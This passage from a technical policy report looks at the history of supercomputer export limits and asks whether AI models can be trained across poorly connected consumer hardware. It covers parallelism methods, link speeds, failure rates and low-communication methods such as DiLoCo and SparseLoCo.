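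There was little evidence that anyone had built weapons this way. GAO found an Indian computing facility that advertised a new design based on clustered workstations and was on a US list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. Nobody in Washington seems to have known much more. During research for the 1998 study, the security agencies gave few answers to questions about which countries could use such computers for which purposes. GAO therefore based its case on what the limits could no longer prevent, and could not show how much harm had followed.

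GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the export control system, most of which did not address clusters. One was to control the switches and cards that join computers together, but officials and companies thought this nearly impossible because factories all over the world made them cheaply. Another, from the Pentagon, was to control machines by the bandwidth between processor and memory, which would have singled out traditional supercomputers, a market of about 300 machines a year.

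### The new measure of 2006

The government eventually stopped trying to control clusters and focused on specialised machines, using a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance. The formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and the supercomputers built around it had unusually fast memory. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion operations per second), so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 teraflops and a machine with ordinary processors above 2.5 teraflops.

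The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the 0.75 threshold took account of the capacity of Chinese clusters already on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The formula also left out computers joined by a local network. Few sales were at stake by then, as the Bureau expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, or six fewer in six months. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. It also complained that officials had neither documented why they chose 0.75 nor assessed what a hostile military could do with the computers that would no longer need one.

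### A supercomputer made of game consoles

In 2010 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, built the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer that used 1,716 Sony PlayStation 3 consoles, according to Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*. It could perform about 500 trillion operations per second and cost $2 million, or $4,000 per trillion. Game Developer's *U.S. Air Force Creates Powerful Supercomputer Out Of PS3s* gives the number of consoles as 1,760 and reports the project director's estimate that an equivalent system of standard computer parts would have cost ten to twenty times as much.

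Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities* lists 168 general-purpose GPUs and 78 servers in the machine alongside the consoles. The laboratory used it to analyse images from spy planes and search large amounts of text, and later opened it to universities for work such as predictive modelling. Image analysis and text search suit a cluster because each console can process its own images or documents and seldom needs to exchange data with the others.

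Condor is good evidence that consumer chips can be combined into a large, cheap computer for this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about a buyer under export limits, because the Air Force could buy whatever it wanted, including the GPUs and fast network links. It also shows a gap in the 2006 formula, under which a foreign laboratory that connected the same consoles over a local network would legally have owned 1,716 small computers.

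### Why the limits gave way

Restricted computers and ordinary ones had come to use the same chips. Developing a competitive processor cost billions of dollars, and only the markets for personal computers and workstations were large enough to pay for it. Supercomputer makers therefore started buying workstation chips, and even Cray built its T3D from processors designed for Digital Equipment's workstations. The expensive machines still differed mainly in how they connected the chips and in the software that coordinated them.

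Goodman and colleagues point out that the computing needed for a problem of a given size stays the same or falls as methods improve. Ordinary computers therefore became powerful enough for one military use after another, and a later rule could not undo this. By 1995, many of the Pentagon's research and design calculations needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues concluded that export limits could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. The same was largely true of codebreaking, the other traditional reason for the limits.

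Many military calculations also split into parts that hardly depend on each other. An engineer might run the same simulation hundreds of times with slightly different inputs, or an analyst might process thousands of separate radar images. In some studies, about 16 networked workstations matched integrated supercomputers on many such tasks. Volunteers' home computers later ran protein simulations, which can be divided in the same way.

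### Calculations that kept needing linked machines

In a weather forecast, the air in each square of the map affects its neighbours at every step, so processors working on adjoining squares must constantly exchange results. Clusters did badly at this, at modelling shallow water, and at solving certain large systems of equations. The U.S. House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China said that problems of this type, where data at one point influence other variables, were common in national security work and that vector machines were especially suitable for them.

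Some military uses also needed faster responses or smaller computers than a cluster could provide. Defence against anti-ship missiles needs an answer within seconds, and a computer in an aircraft has to be small and light. Goodman and colleagues found several such uses starting at about 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, including military weather forecasting and battlefield surveillance. Export limits could still have some effect on these uses after they had stopped mattering for weapons design. But a limit in MTOPS did not distinguish these uses from weapons design, because it measured the processors and took little account of the links between them.

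### Two conditions for a limit on AI chips

A limit on AI chips would fail in the same way if chips on general sale became fast enough for the use that governments want to prevent. This has begun to happen with single chips, as the best gaming cards already exceed the US threshold of 4,800 TPP. Regulators can either raise the threshold, as they did throughout the 1990s, or keep controlling a consumer product. Waiting helps the buyer if governments want to deny one fixed capability, but it matters less if they want to keep a rival some years behind, because the best chips improve too.

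The limit would also fail if the work split into nearly independent parts. Running a finished model for many users splits this way, since each conversation can have its own chip or small group of chips. Training a large model is more like the weather forecast, and whether a room of ordinary chips can do it depends on how much data they must exchange.

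## Why do many chips not add up to one large one?

A model trains in steps, and in the standard method no chip can start a step until it has the results of the previous one. First, in the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the network layer by layer, and the network predicts each next token. The chips then compare the predictions with the actual text to calculate the error. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would change the error. Chips that processed different parts of the batch then exchange their gradients, average them, and use the average to update the parameters.

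Even small delays at each step add up over a long training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 took about 235,000 training steps. One extra minute per step would have added more than five months to the run.

### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each worker (one chip or a group of chips) holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The workers exchange gradients only once per step, but each gradient contains one value for every parameter. The number of useful copies is also limited, because each needs a share of the batch. Developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely without affecting the quality of the model (*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, 2022).

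In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the chip with the next layers. The backward pass sends the same amount of data in the other direction. Developers cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline, but the later chips have nothing to do at the start of a batch, until the first microbatch reaches them, and run out of work again at the end, while the earlier chips finish the backward pass. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give this idle time as a fraction of the ideal computing time:

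idle fraction = (p − 1) / m

Here p is the number of stages in the pipeline and m is the number of microbatches. With eight stages and 64 microbatches, the figure is 7/64, or 11%. With only eight microbatches, it is 88%.

Tensor parallelism splits the individual layers. Several chips each multiply part of the same table of numbers, and they have to combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Narayanan and colleagues calculate how many numbers pipeline and tensor parallelism send for each microbatch:

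pipeline: b × s × h between neighbouring stages, in each direction

tensor: 8 × b × s × h × (t − 1) / t per chip, for every layer

In these formulas b is the number of text sequences in the microbatch, s the number of tokens in a sequence, h the width of the model (how many numbers it keeps for each token) and t the number of chips that share a layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. With 16-bit numbers, sequences of 2,048 tokens and eight chips to a layer, each worker would have to send the following:

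| Method | What it sends | How often | Amount | Time at 60 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Activations, and their gradients on the way back | Every sequence | 0.1 GB | 13 seconds |
| Tensor | Partial results from all 96 layers | Every sequence | 34 GB | 75 minutes |
| Data | Gradients for all parameters | Once per batch | 700 GB | 26 hours |

A batch in this example has 1,536 sequences, so tensor parallelism sends far more in total than data parallelism does. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend using tensor parallelism only among chips in the same server, where links are fastest. They use pipeline parallelism to spread a larger model over several servers, and data parallelism to add copies once the model fits. Even on a cluster with fast links throughout, a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

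The required link speed depends on how long a training step takes. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that 1,024 of NVIDIA's A100 chips could train GPT-3 in 34 days, or about 31 seconds per step. To hold the gradient exchange to 5% of that time, each copy of the model would have to send its 700 GB in about 1.5 seconds, or roughly 450 GB per second. Carrying that much would take 60,000 home internet lines of 60 Mbit/s.

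### Fitting the model into memory

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 1,342 GB:

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1,342 GB

1,342 GB ÷ 24 GB per card = 55.9, so 56 cards

A 24 GB gaming card is therefore far too small to hold a copy. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster in which a single server has eight NVIDIA B200 chips with 192 GB each. Together they have 1,536 GB, which is enough to hold all the parameters.

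The 56 cards would have no room left for training. Adam, a common method for updating parameters, keeps two running averages for each parameter, and the gradient adds another number. If these three numbers and the parameter itself each took two bytes, the total would be 5,368 GB, which would fill 224 cards. Developers often store some of them in four bytes, and the activations also need space. Each copy of the model would therefore be spread over hundreds of cards that exchange data for every sequence, in addition to any exchange between copies. A pipeline with 224 stages would also need more than 2,200 microbatches to keep its idle fraction at 10%.

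Some software keeps part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory and loads it onto the card when needed. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), a study of training on poorly connected machines, tested this method with layers the size of GPT-3's. This method took about 65% longer than a pipeline across the same machines, although it was faster than the pipeline for a smaller model.

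### Synchronising over a home connection

Epoch AI calculates what would happen if developers trained DeepSeek V3 with plain data parallelism and each copy of the model had one home internet line. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with up to 63 million per step, and Epoch AI assumes 32-bit gradients and a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s:

14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps

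2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days per step

235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or some 5,000 years

The factor of two covers sending the gradients out and getting the combined result back. The calculation does not depend on chip speed, so faster cards or more copies would not shorten the transfer. Epoch AI also calculates that the largest model such a line could synchronise within ten minutes has only about 600 million parameters.

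Different assumptions shorten the time, but not by enough. 16-bit gradients would halve it. With a 10 Gbit/s business line, each step would take 72 minutes and the run 32 years. If 56 homes shared one copy of the model, each would send only its own part of the gradient. A step would then take about three and a half hours and the run 95 years, not counting the activations the homes would have to exchange. Instead, developers who train over the internet use methods that exchange compressed updates only occasionally, which can cut traffic a hundredfold or more.

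### How fast the links are

The fastest links join chips in the same server or rack. NVIDIA lists 3.6 TB per second for each Rubin chip, counting both directions, which is twice the speed of the previous generation, Blackwell. Between racks, data goes through network cards. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists an 800 Gbit/s card with each Blackwell Ultra chip, and Rubin doubles this. The table shows how long one link of each kind would take to send DeepSeek V3's 1,342 GB once.

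| Link | Speed in one direction | Time for 1,342 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink in a Rubin rack | 1.8 TB/s | 0.7 seconds |
| PCIe Gen 5 slot in an ordinary computer | 64 GB/s | 21 seconds |
| Data-centre network card, 800 Gbit/s | 100 GB/s | 13 seconds |
| Business internet line, 10 Gbit/s | 1.25 GB/s | 18 minutes |
| Home upload, 60 Mbit/s | 0.0075 GB/s | 2 days |

The home figure may be too high. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* found median upload speeds of 39 Mbit/s on desktop computers and 22 Mbit/s on mobile devices.

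Links in a data centre also work in parallel, since each chip has its own link. Google's new network can join 134,000 of the company's AI chips and carry up to 47 petabits (47 million gigabits) per second between the two halves of the system, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026).

Large companies have built similar capacity between data centres. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes links of 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions. These links are still a bottleneck compared with the network inside a building, because the chips can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the layer joining the buildings can carry. Delay also grows with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages between Meta's buildings take 30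 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of a model inside one building or part of one, and sends only gradients between buildings.

Distance alone does not rule out joint training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a network of 23 sites along 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, with 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites. It could synchronise a model of 72 trillion parameters in about 220 milliseconds, only 24 of them due to distance. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But each link would match the combined upload capacity of 100 million home connections, so the plan suits a company that can lay its own cables.

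### Why wider models suffer less from slow links

Larger models need more communication in total, but with pipeline parallelism, communication grows more slowly than computation. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. If each stage of a pipeline multiplies two n-by-n tables, it does about n³ multiplications but sends on only n² numbers. Doubling n means eight times the arithmetic and four times the data, so the chip computes twice as long for every number it sends. In a language model, most of the computation for a given text grows with the square of the model's width, while the activations grow only in proportion to the width, so doubling the width also doubles the computation per number sent.

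One test ran 12 model layers on 12 servers connected by 500 Mbit/s links, each with one V100, an older data-centre GPU. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with a small model, 32% with a model of width 4,096 and 82% at GPT-3's width. A network delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly typical between continents, cut these figures to 3%, 15% and 60%.

These results make slow links less of an obstacle than the 5,000-year calculation suggests, but 500 Mbit/s is eight times Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed. At that home speed, utilisation at GPT-3's width would fall from 82% to little more than a third if the GPUs sat idle during the extra transfer time. The square-cube law doesn't help data parallelism, whose traffic grows with the number of parameters. It applies in theory to tensor parallelism, which at 500 Mbit/s would become practical only for layers more than five times as wide as GPT-3's.

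Faster chips also need faster links, because they finish their share of the work sooner. Ryabinin and colleagues ran a standard model on 400 T4s, which are low-power data-centre GPUs, and then on 56 of the much faster A100s, over a cloud provider's ordinary network. The T4s processed 8.8 samples per second, 46% of the 19.3 they would have managed with a perfect network. The A100s processed 8.0, or 32% of a possible 25.1. Together the two groups processed 13.4, or 30% of a possible 44.4, even with software designed for mixed and unreliable machines.

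### Utilisation

Clusters of identical chips with fast links also fall well short of their listed speed. Narayanan and colleagues reached 43% to 52% of peak on up to 3,072 A100s, and Epoch AI assumes 30% for a very large modern run. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) gives the cost of a run as proportional to the total computation divided by utilisation. A group of chips at 10% utilisation therefore needs three times as many chip-hours as a group at 30% for the same computation.

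Adding chips can stop speeding up training altogether. Narayanan and colleagues compared their combination of all three methods with ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism that spreads the parameters over all the chips and fetches them when needed. In a test with a model of GPT-3's size, they estimated that training with ZeRO-3 would take 90 days on 384 GPUs, 74 days on 768 and still 74 days on 1,536, because each GPU's speed halved when the number of GPUs doubled from 768. With the combined methods, the time fell from 84 to 43 to 23 days. Both set-ups used GPUs with the same listed speed and the same fast network, so total FLOP/s or TPP would show no difference between them at the same number of GPUs.

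### Slow and broken chips

A step usually ends only when the slowest card has finished. Suppose 50 cards need 10 seconds for their share of the work and 50 older cards need 20. Their combined speed equals that of 75 of the faster cards, but with equal shares the group works only as fast as 50. A developer can give the older cards less work if their speed is predictable.

Stragglers, or workers that fall behind, are common even among identical chips. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) found that stragglers added about 32% to training time and wasted 24% of GPU resources. The delays came mainly from the network and partly from the ordinary processors that prepare the data, and none came from the GPUs' own calculations. Lablup, which helps run a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, cites a study of much larger clusters in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024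 GPUs ran into a slow component, with an average delay of 35%. In Lablup's own cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, partly because those three had become slow. Lablup and its partners also had a storage problem that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four, so a successful small trial is weak evidence that a large run will work.

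Outright failures become more frequent with every chip added. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) similarly estimates a 91% chance that GPU faults alone will stop a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs in any three hours. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes of useful work, or 44%. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta raised the useful share of time to 80% by letting unaffected copies of the model continue during a repair.

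Google DeepMind simulated even larger numbers of chips in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), assuming that each chip fails once a year. In standard training, 150,000 chips did useful work 72% of the time and 2.4 million chips only 18%, so sixteen times as many chips did only four times as much work. Software that continues with the remaining chips after a failure raised the share for 2.4 million chips to 40%. Replacing a few fast chips with many slow ones causes more failures, because failures depend on the number of chips and not on their speed.

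Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines with such errors, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta could examine the machines and repeat the calculation on them, which would be much harder with computers in strangers' homes. Epoch AI nevertheless regards mixed hardware, unreliable participants and the lack of trust between them as solvable engineering problems, and considers low bandwidth a more important problem.

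### Extra power use

Idle chips still draw power, so low utilisation raises the electricity needed for each useful operation. Smaller cards raise it further because a model needs more of them. A 24 GB gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so the 56 cards needed to hold DeepSeek V3's parameters would draw up to about 25 kilowatts, not counting the computers around them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs that use about 140 kilowatts in total. Seven of those GPUs have enough memory for the same parameters, and their share of the rack's power is about 14 kilowatts.

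Large training jobs also make power demand swing, which can destabilise the grid. Microsoft smooths the swings partly by giving the GPUs extra work when demand drops, which uses more energy, and partly by storing energy on site. Scattered home computers would spread the swings over many local grids, but each owner would pay for the time a card spends waiting for data.

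## How can a model be trained over slow links and on mismatched chips?

In standard training, all groups of chips exchange results at every step. Over home internet lines, those exchanges alone would make DeepSeek V3's training take about 5,000 years. In low-communication training, each group instead works alone for many steps and then sends a compressed update. Researchers have tested this well with a few groups that are each a good cluster, but they know much less about thousands of groups or groups too weak to hold the model.

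### Training alone, then averaging

The idea of training several copies of a model separately and averaging them is decades old. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and it trains in rounds:

1. Every group of chips copies the shared parameters, θ.
2. Each group takes H ordinary training steps alone, on its own share of the text. Group i ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
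3. Each group sends the difference between the old and the new parameters, known as the pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The groups average the k differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k
5. The average updates the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences from the starting value are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 1.00 gives 0.93, the average of the two results.

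Douillard and colleagues got poor results from plain averaging. They added momentum, a running total m of the changes from earlier rounds:

m ← β × m + Δ

θ ← θ − α × (Δ + β × m)

Here α sets the size of the update, and β, often 0.9, sets how much of the earlier changes to keep. A parameter that moves in the same direction round after round therefore moves faster.

In the main test, eight groups trained a model of 150 million parameters, each taking 500 local steps per round. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Standard data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same text and computation, although it exchanged results 500 times as often. A single group that took eight times as many small steps did best, at 14.72, but needed eight times as long.

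Douillard and colleagues also varied the length of a round and found that rounds shorter than 500 steps brought little further improvement. Rounds of 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9% compared with rounds of 50. In the DeepSeek V3 example, 500 local steps would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the transfer time from about 5,000 years to about ten.

The test model was more than 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek V3. It had also trained normally for 24,000 steps before the groups separated, although separating them from the start made the result only slightly worse.

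### What each extra group costs

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with 30 local steps per round. They compared the final loss, the model's average error on unseen text, with that of standard training on the same amount of text:

| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
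|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More groups made the result worse, but larger models suffered less. Larger models also coped better with long rounds.

A loss that is 1% higher sounds trivial, but loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which N is the number of parameters and k the number of groups:

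loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × k^0.0116

They gave each model 20 tokens of text per parameter, so computation grows with the square of N. To cancel out the effect of k groups, a developer would therefore need more computation by this factor:

k^(2 × 0.0116 / 0.0985) ≈ k^0.24

Training across eight groups takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training in one. Epoch AI puts the figure at 1.5, working from the same study, and assumes that every further eightfold increase in the number of groups multiplies the compute by another 1.5. Going from one group to 10,000 takes 4.43 eightfold increases, and 1.5^4.43 is about 6. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP in one data centre would therefore take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP across 10,000 groups.

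Epoch AI itself calls this estimate naive. The study tested at most eight groups, so the estimate extrapolates to 1,250 times as many, and small differences within the tested range become large at 10,000 groups. The fitted formula gives a factor of almost nine at 10,000 groups, but the measured losses of the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone imply a factor of 1.35 at eight groups and only about four at 10,000.

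Charles and colleagues also leave open which formula is right. Of the four they tried, the one that best predicted a model they had held back puts the number of groups in an exponent, so a small error in the fit becomes enormous at 10,000 groups.

The groups also have to split each batch of text. In the fit, the best total batch size only doubles when the number of groups rises from one to eight, so each group works on about a quarter as much text per step. If 10,000 groups split DeepSeek V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each would get 6,300 tokens, the length of a long magazine article.

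Google DeepMind's later paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* suggests one reason why extra groups help less and less. It reports that the groups' pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to each other, meaning that the groups change the model in nearly unrelated ways. The average of M such changes, each of length R, has a length of only about R / √M, which is 35% of R with eight groups and 1% with 10,000.

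The team responded by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 groups and a model of 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on tests with images from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight groups, the same method reached 37.6, although scores on text were about the same as with 16.

The penalty for splitting training across a company's four or eight sites is therefore small and reasonably well measured, but nobody has measured it for a network of 10,000 homes.

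### Sending less in each exchange

Even occasional exchanges need fast links if each one contains a number for every parameter. Charles and colleagues simulated the link speed needed to keep the chips busy half the time while training a model of DeepSeek V3's size. Standard training needed 324 Gbit/s. Taking 100 local steps between exchanges cut that to 4.3 Gbit/s, and taking 300 cut it to 1.7 Gbit/s, which is still 28 times the typical home upload speed.

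SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, therefore sends only the largest changes. Earlier attempts to do this had damaged the model, because DiLoCo's momentum works badly with messages that leave most values out. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, dropped the shared momentum and let each group keep a private record, eᵢ, of everything it has not yet sent:

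1. Add the new pseudo-gradient to the record: eᵢ ← 0.95 × eᵢ + Δᵢ
2. Divide the record into chunks of 4,096 values and pick the largest few in each chunk, ignoring the sign.
3. Round these to 2 bits each and send them.
4. Subtract what was sent from the record, and keep the rest for later rounds.

Suppose a parameter should move by 0.1 every round, which is too small a change to be selected. Its entry in the record grows from 0.1 to 0.195, then 0.285, and so on until it is among the largest and the group sends it. The record therefore accumulates steady changes much as momentum does.

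Two bits can distinguish only four levels, so the sender sorts the chosen values into four bins and adds a short table of each bin's average.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model of 512 million parameters, with eight groups. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo ran 15 local steps between exchanges. DeMo, also in the table, exchanges small messages at every step.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent by each group | Final loss |
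|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.8% of values | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Sending 3.1% of the values gave almost the same loss as standard training while using about 1/900 of the traffic. Sending 0.8% noticeably increased the loss. The largest model in these experiments had 2 billion parameters.

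The best-known use of SparseLoCo is Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters that its developers trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a setting between the two in the table. Each group sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.6%. A value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the chunk, since 12 bits can number exactly 4,096 places. They report that this compressed the messages more than 146 times, which matches the arithmetic:

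uncompressed: 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 values × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 = 146.3

The factor assumes 32-bit original values. Many developers already exchange 16-bit values, and the saving over those is 73-fold. Positions take up most of the compressed message. In theory 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that encoding them that compactly took too much extra work.

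The groups also took 30 local steps per round, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged 32-bit gradients at every step. For a model of DeepSeek V3's size, each message would shrink to 18 GB. A 60 Mbit/s line would upload one message in 41 minutes and all 7,800 messages of the run in about seven months.

Each group must also download every other group's message, because the groups choose different values to send and their messages can't be combined into one compact sum. With 20 groups, each would download about 350 GB per round, which would take about an hour and a half at 500 Mbit/s.

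How few bits each value can use depends on the rest of the method. In Google DeepMind's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, which sends a value for every parameter, 4-bit values raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2-bit values raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo probably works with 2 bits because each group keeps the rounding errors in its record and corrects them later.

### Sending the update in pieces

Even a compressed update can leave the chips waiting if it is all sent at the end of a round. Google DeepMind's *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) solved this by dividing the model into fragments and sending each at a different time during the round. The chips continue training while a fragment is in transit, and they insert the updated fragment a step or two later. The team found that this delay hardly affects the model.

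For example, a model of 12 billion parameters takes up 24 GB at 16 bits per parameter. To send all of it during one five-second training step, a group would need a link of about 38 Gbit/s. If the group splits the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, 1.6 Gbit/s is enough. The total traffic is the same, but it is spread evenly across the steps and the chips don't have to wait. According to Epoch AI, combining local steps, streaming and 4-bit values cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold.

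### When no site can hold the whole model

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo let sites exchange data less often, but this doesn't reduce the memory each site needs, because every site holds a complete copy of the model. Training takes at least eight bytes per parameter, so a 24 GB gaming card could train a model of at most 3 billion parameters on its own. Each participant in training Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200s, a server with 1,536 GB of GPU memory.

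Weaker machines therefore have to split the model among themselves, usually by layers, as in pipeline parallelism. A single layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 GB at 16 bits, so many consumer cards could hold one (Long 2024, *Decentralized Training Looms*). Long founded Pluralis Research, which develops such methods, and wrote the essay to argue for them. Long also concedes that a collection of small machines may do less work per watt than data-centre hardware.

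A fixed pipeline stops when one machine drops out. SWARM, the method Ryabinin and colleagues used in their slow-network tests, therefore gives several machines the same layers. Each piece of work takes a random route through the available machines, and when failures leave too few machines for some layers, others switch to those layers. Their largest run used T4 GPUs on links slower than 200 Mbit/s. Because the model's layers shared parameters, it stored 1 billion parameters but required computation similar to that of a 13-billion-parameter model.

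A pipeline has to pass on activations for every piece of text, and these are harder to compress than gradients because an error in an activation grows as it passes through all later layers, while an error in a gradient affects one update. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes Pluralis Research's solution, which is to restrict what a layer can produce. At GPT-3's width, a layer normally passes on 12,288 numbers per token. If the design forces those numbers to follow a fixed pattern that about 120 numbers can describe, the sender transmits only the 120, and the next machine rebuilds the full set.

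The company reports compressing activations up to 100-fold over 80 Mbit/s connections with no loss of training quality. In the GPT-3 example, a 100-fold reduction would cut the transfer time at 60 Mbit/s from 13 seconds per text sequence to 0.13 seconds. Network latency would still slow training, as it did in SWARM's tests, because compression does not reduce it.

According to Epoch AI, Pluralis used this approach, which it calls Protocol Models, to train a model with 8 billion parameters and, on volunteers' machines, another with 7.5 billion. DeepSeek V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as either, and each copy would need over 200 gaming cards.

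*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. Several machines share one copy of the model, and each machine compares its layers only with the same layers in other copies, using SparseLoCo's compression. In principle, a group of weak machines could then replace a single strong site.

*DeToNATION* (From et al., 2026) adapts DeMo to models too large for one chip. It splits the model among the chips of one server and sends only the fast-changing parts of the gradients to other servers. Training was much faster than with standard methods and reached a similar loss, but the chips inside each server still need good links.

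Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to divide the work. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Epoch AI describes systems that put different experts on different machines, so that no machine needs them all.

A more radical approach is to stop passing errors back through the whole model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides the network into blocks and gives each block its own training target. Each block learns to recover the correct next token from a noisy version of it, with a different amount of noise for each block. A worker can therefore train one block without input from the others. The finished model generates text by passing pure noise through the blocks.

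In the best run, a network of three blocks reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for the same kind of network trained normally. A worker needed only a few gigabytes of GPU memory. But these were small networks that learned to predict single bytes of Wikipedia text, far from a modern language model, and the best run took place on one GPU.

Dividing the model into smaller blocks also made the results worse. With about 12 layers in total, three blocks of four layers reached a loss of 2.20 in a short run, while 12 blocks of one layer reached 2.73. This is a poor sign for very weak chips, since they can hold only small blocks.

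Late updates were another problem. In Toth and Oprisa's simulated network, the model learned as well as in lockstep training when 86% of updates arrived in time, but clearly worse when fewer than about 60% did. When they trained over the public internet, every update arrived in a short test with three machines, and the loss fell from 5.58 to 1.81 in a larger run. The transport works, but the quality was well below that of the single-GPU run.

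### Chips that run at different speeds

DiLoCo lets each group use its own kind of chip, but the original version waits for the slowest group at the end of every round. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes this wait. The groups, or "learners", send their fragments to a central program called the syncer. The syncer needs only a minimum number of groups, which can be as low as one, to update a fragment. Once it reaches that minimum, it allows a short grace period for others to report while the chips keep computing.

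The syncer also decides how much each group's contribution counts:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

The first factor gives more weight to groups that processed more text in total. The second gives more weight to groups that processed more text per step, because their updates are less noisy. A group that takes half as many steps with the same batch size gets half the weight, and a group that takes the same number of steps with half the batch size gets a quarter.

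The researchers tested this on eight groups of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with four groups on each of two generations. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team also added 10% random variation. The model had 2 billion parameters.

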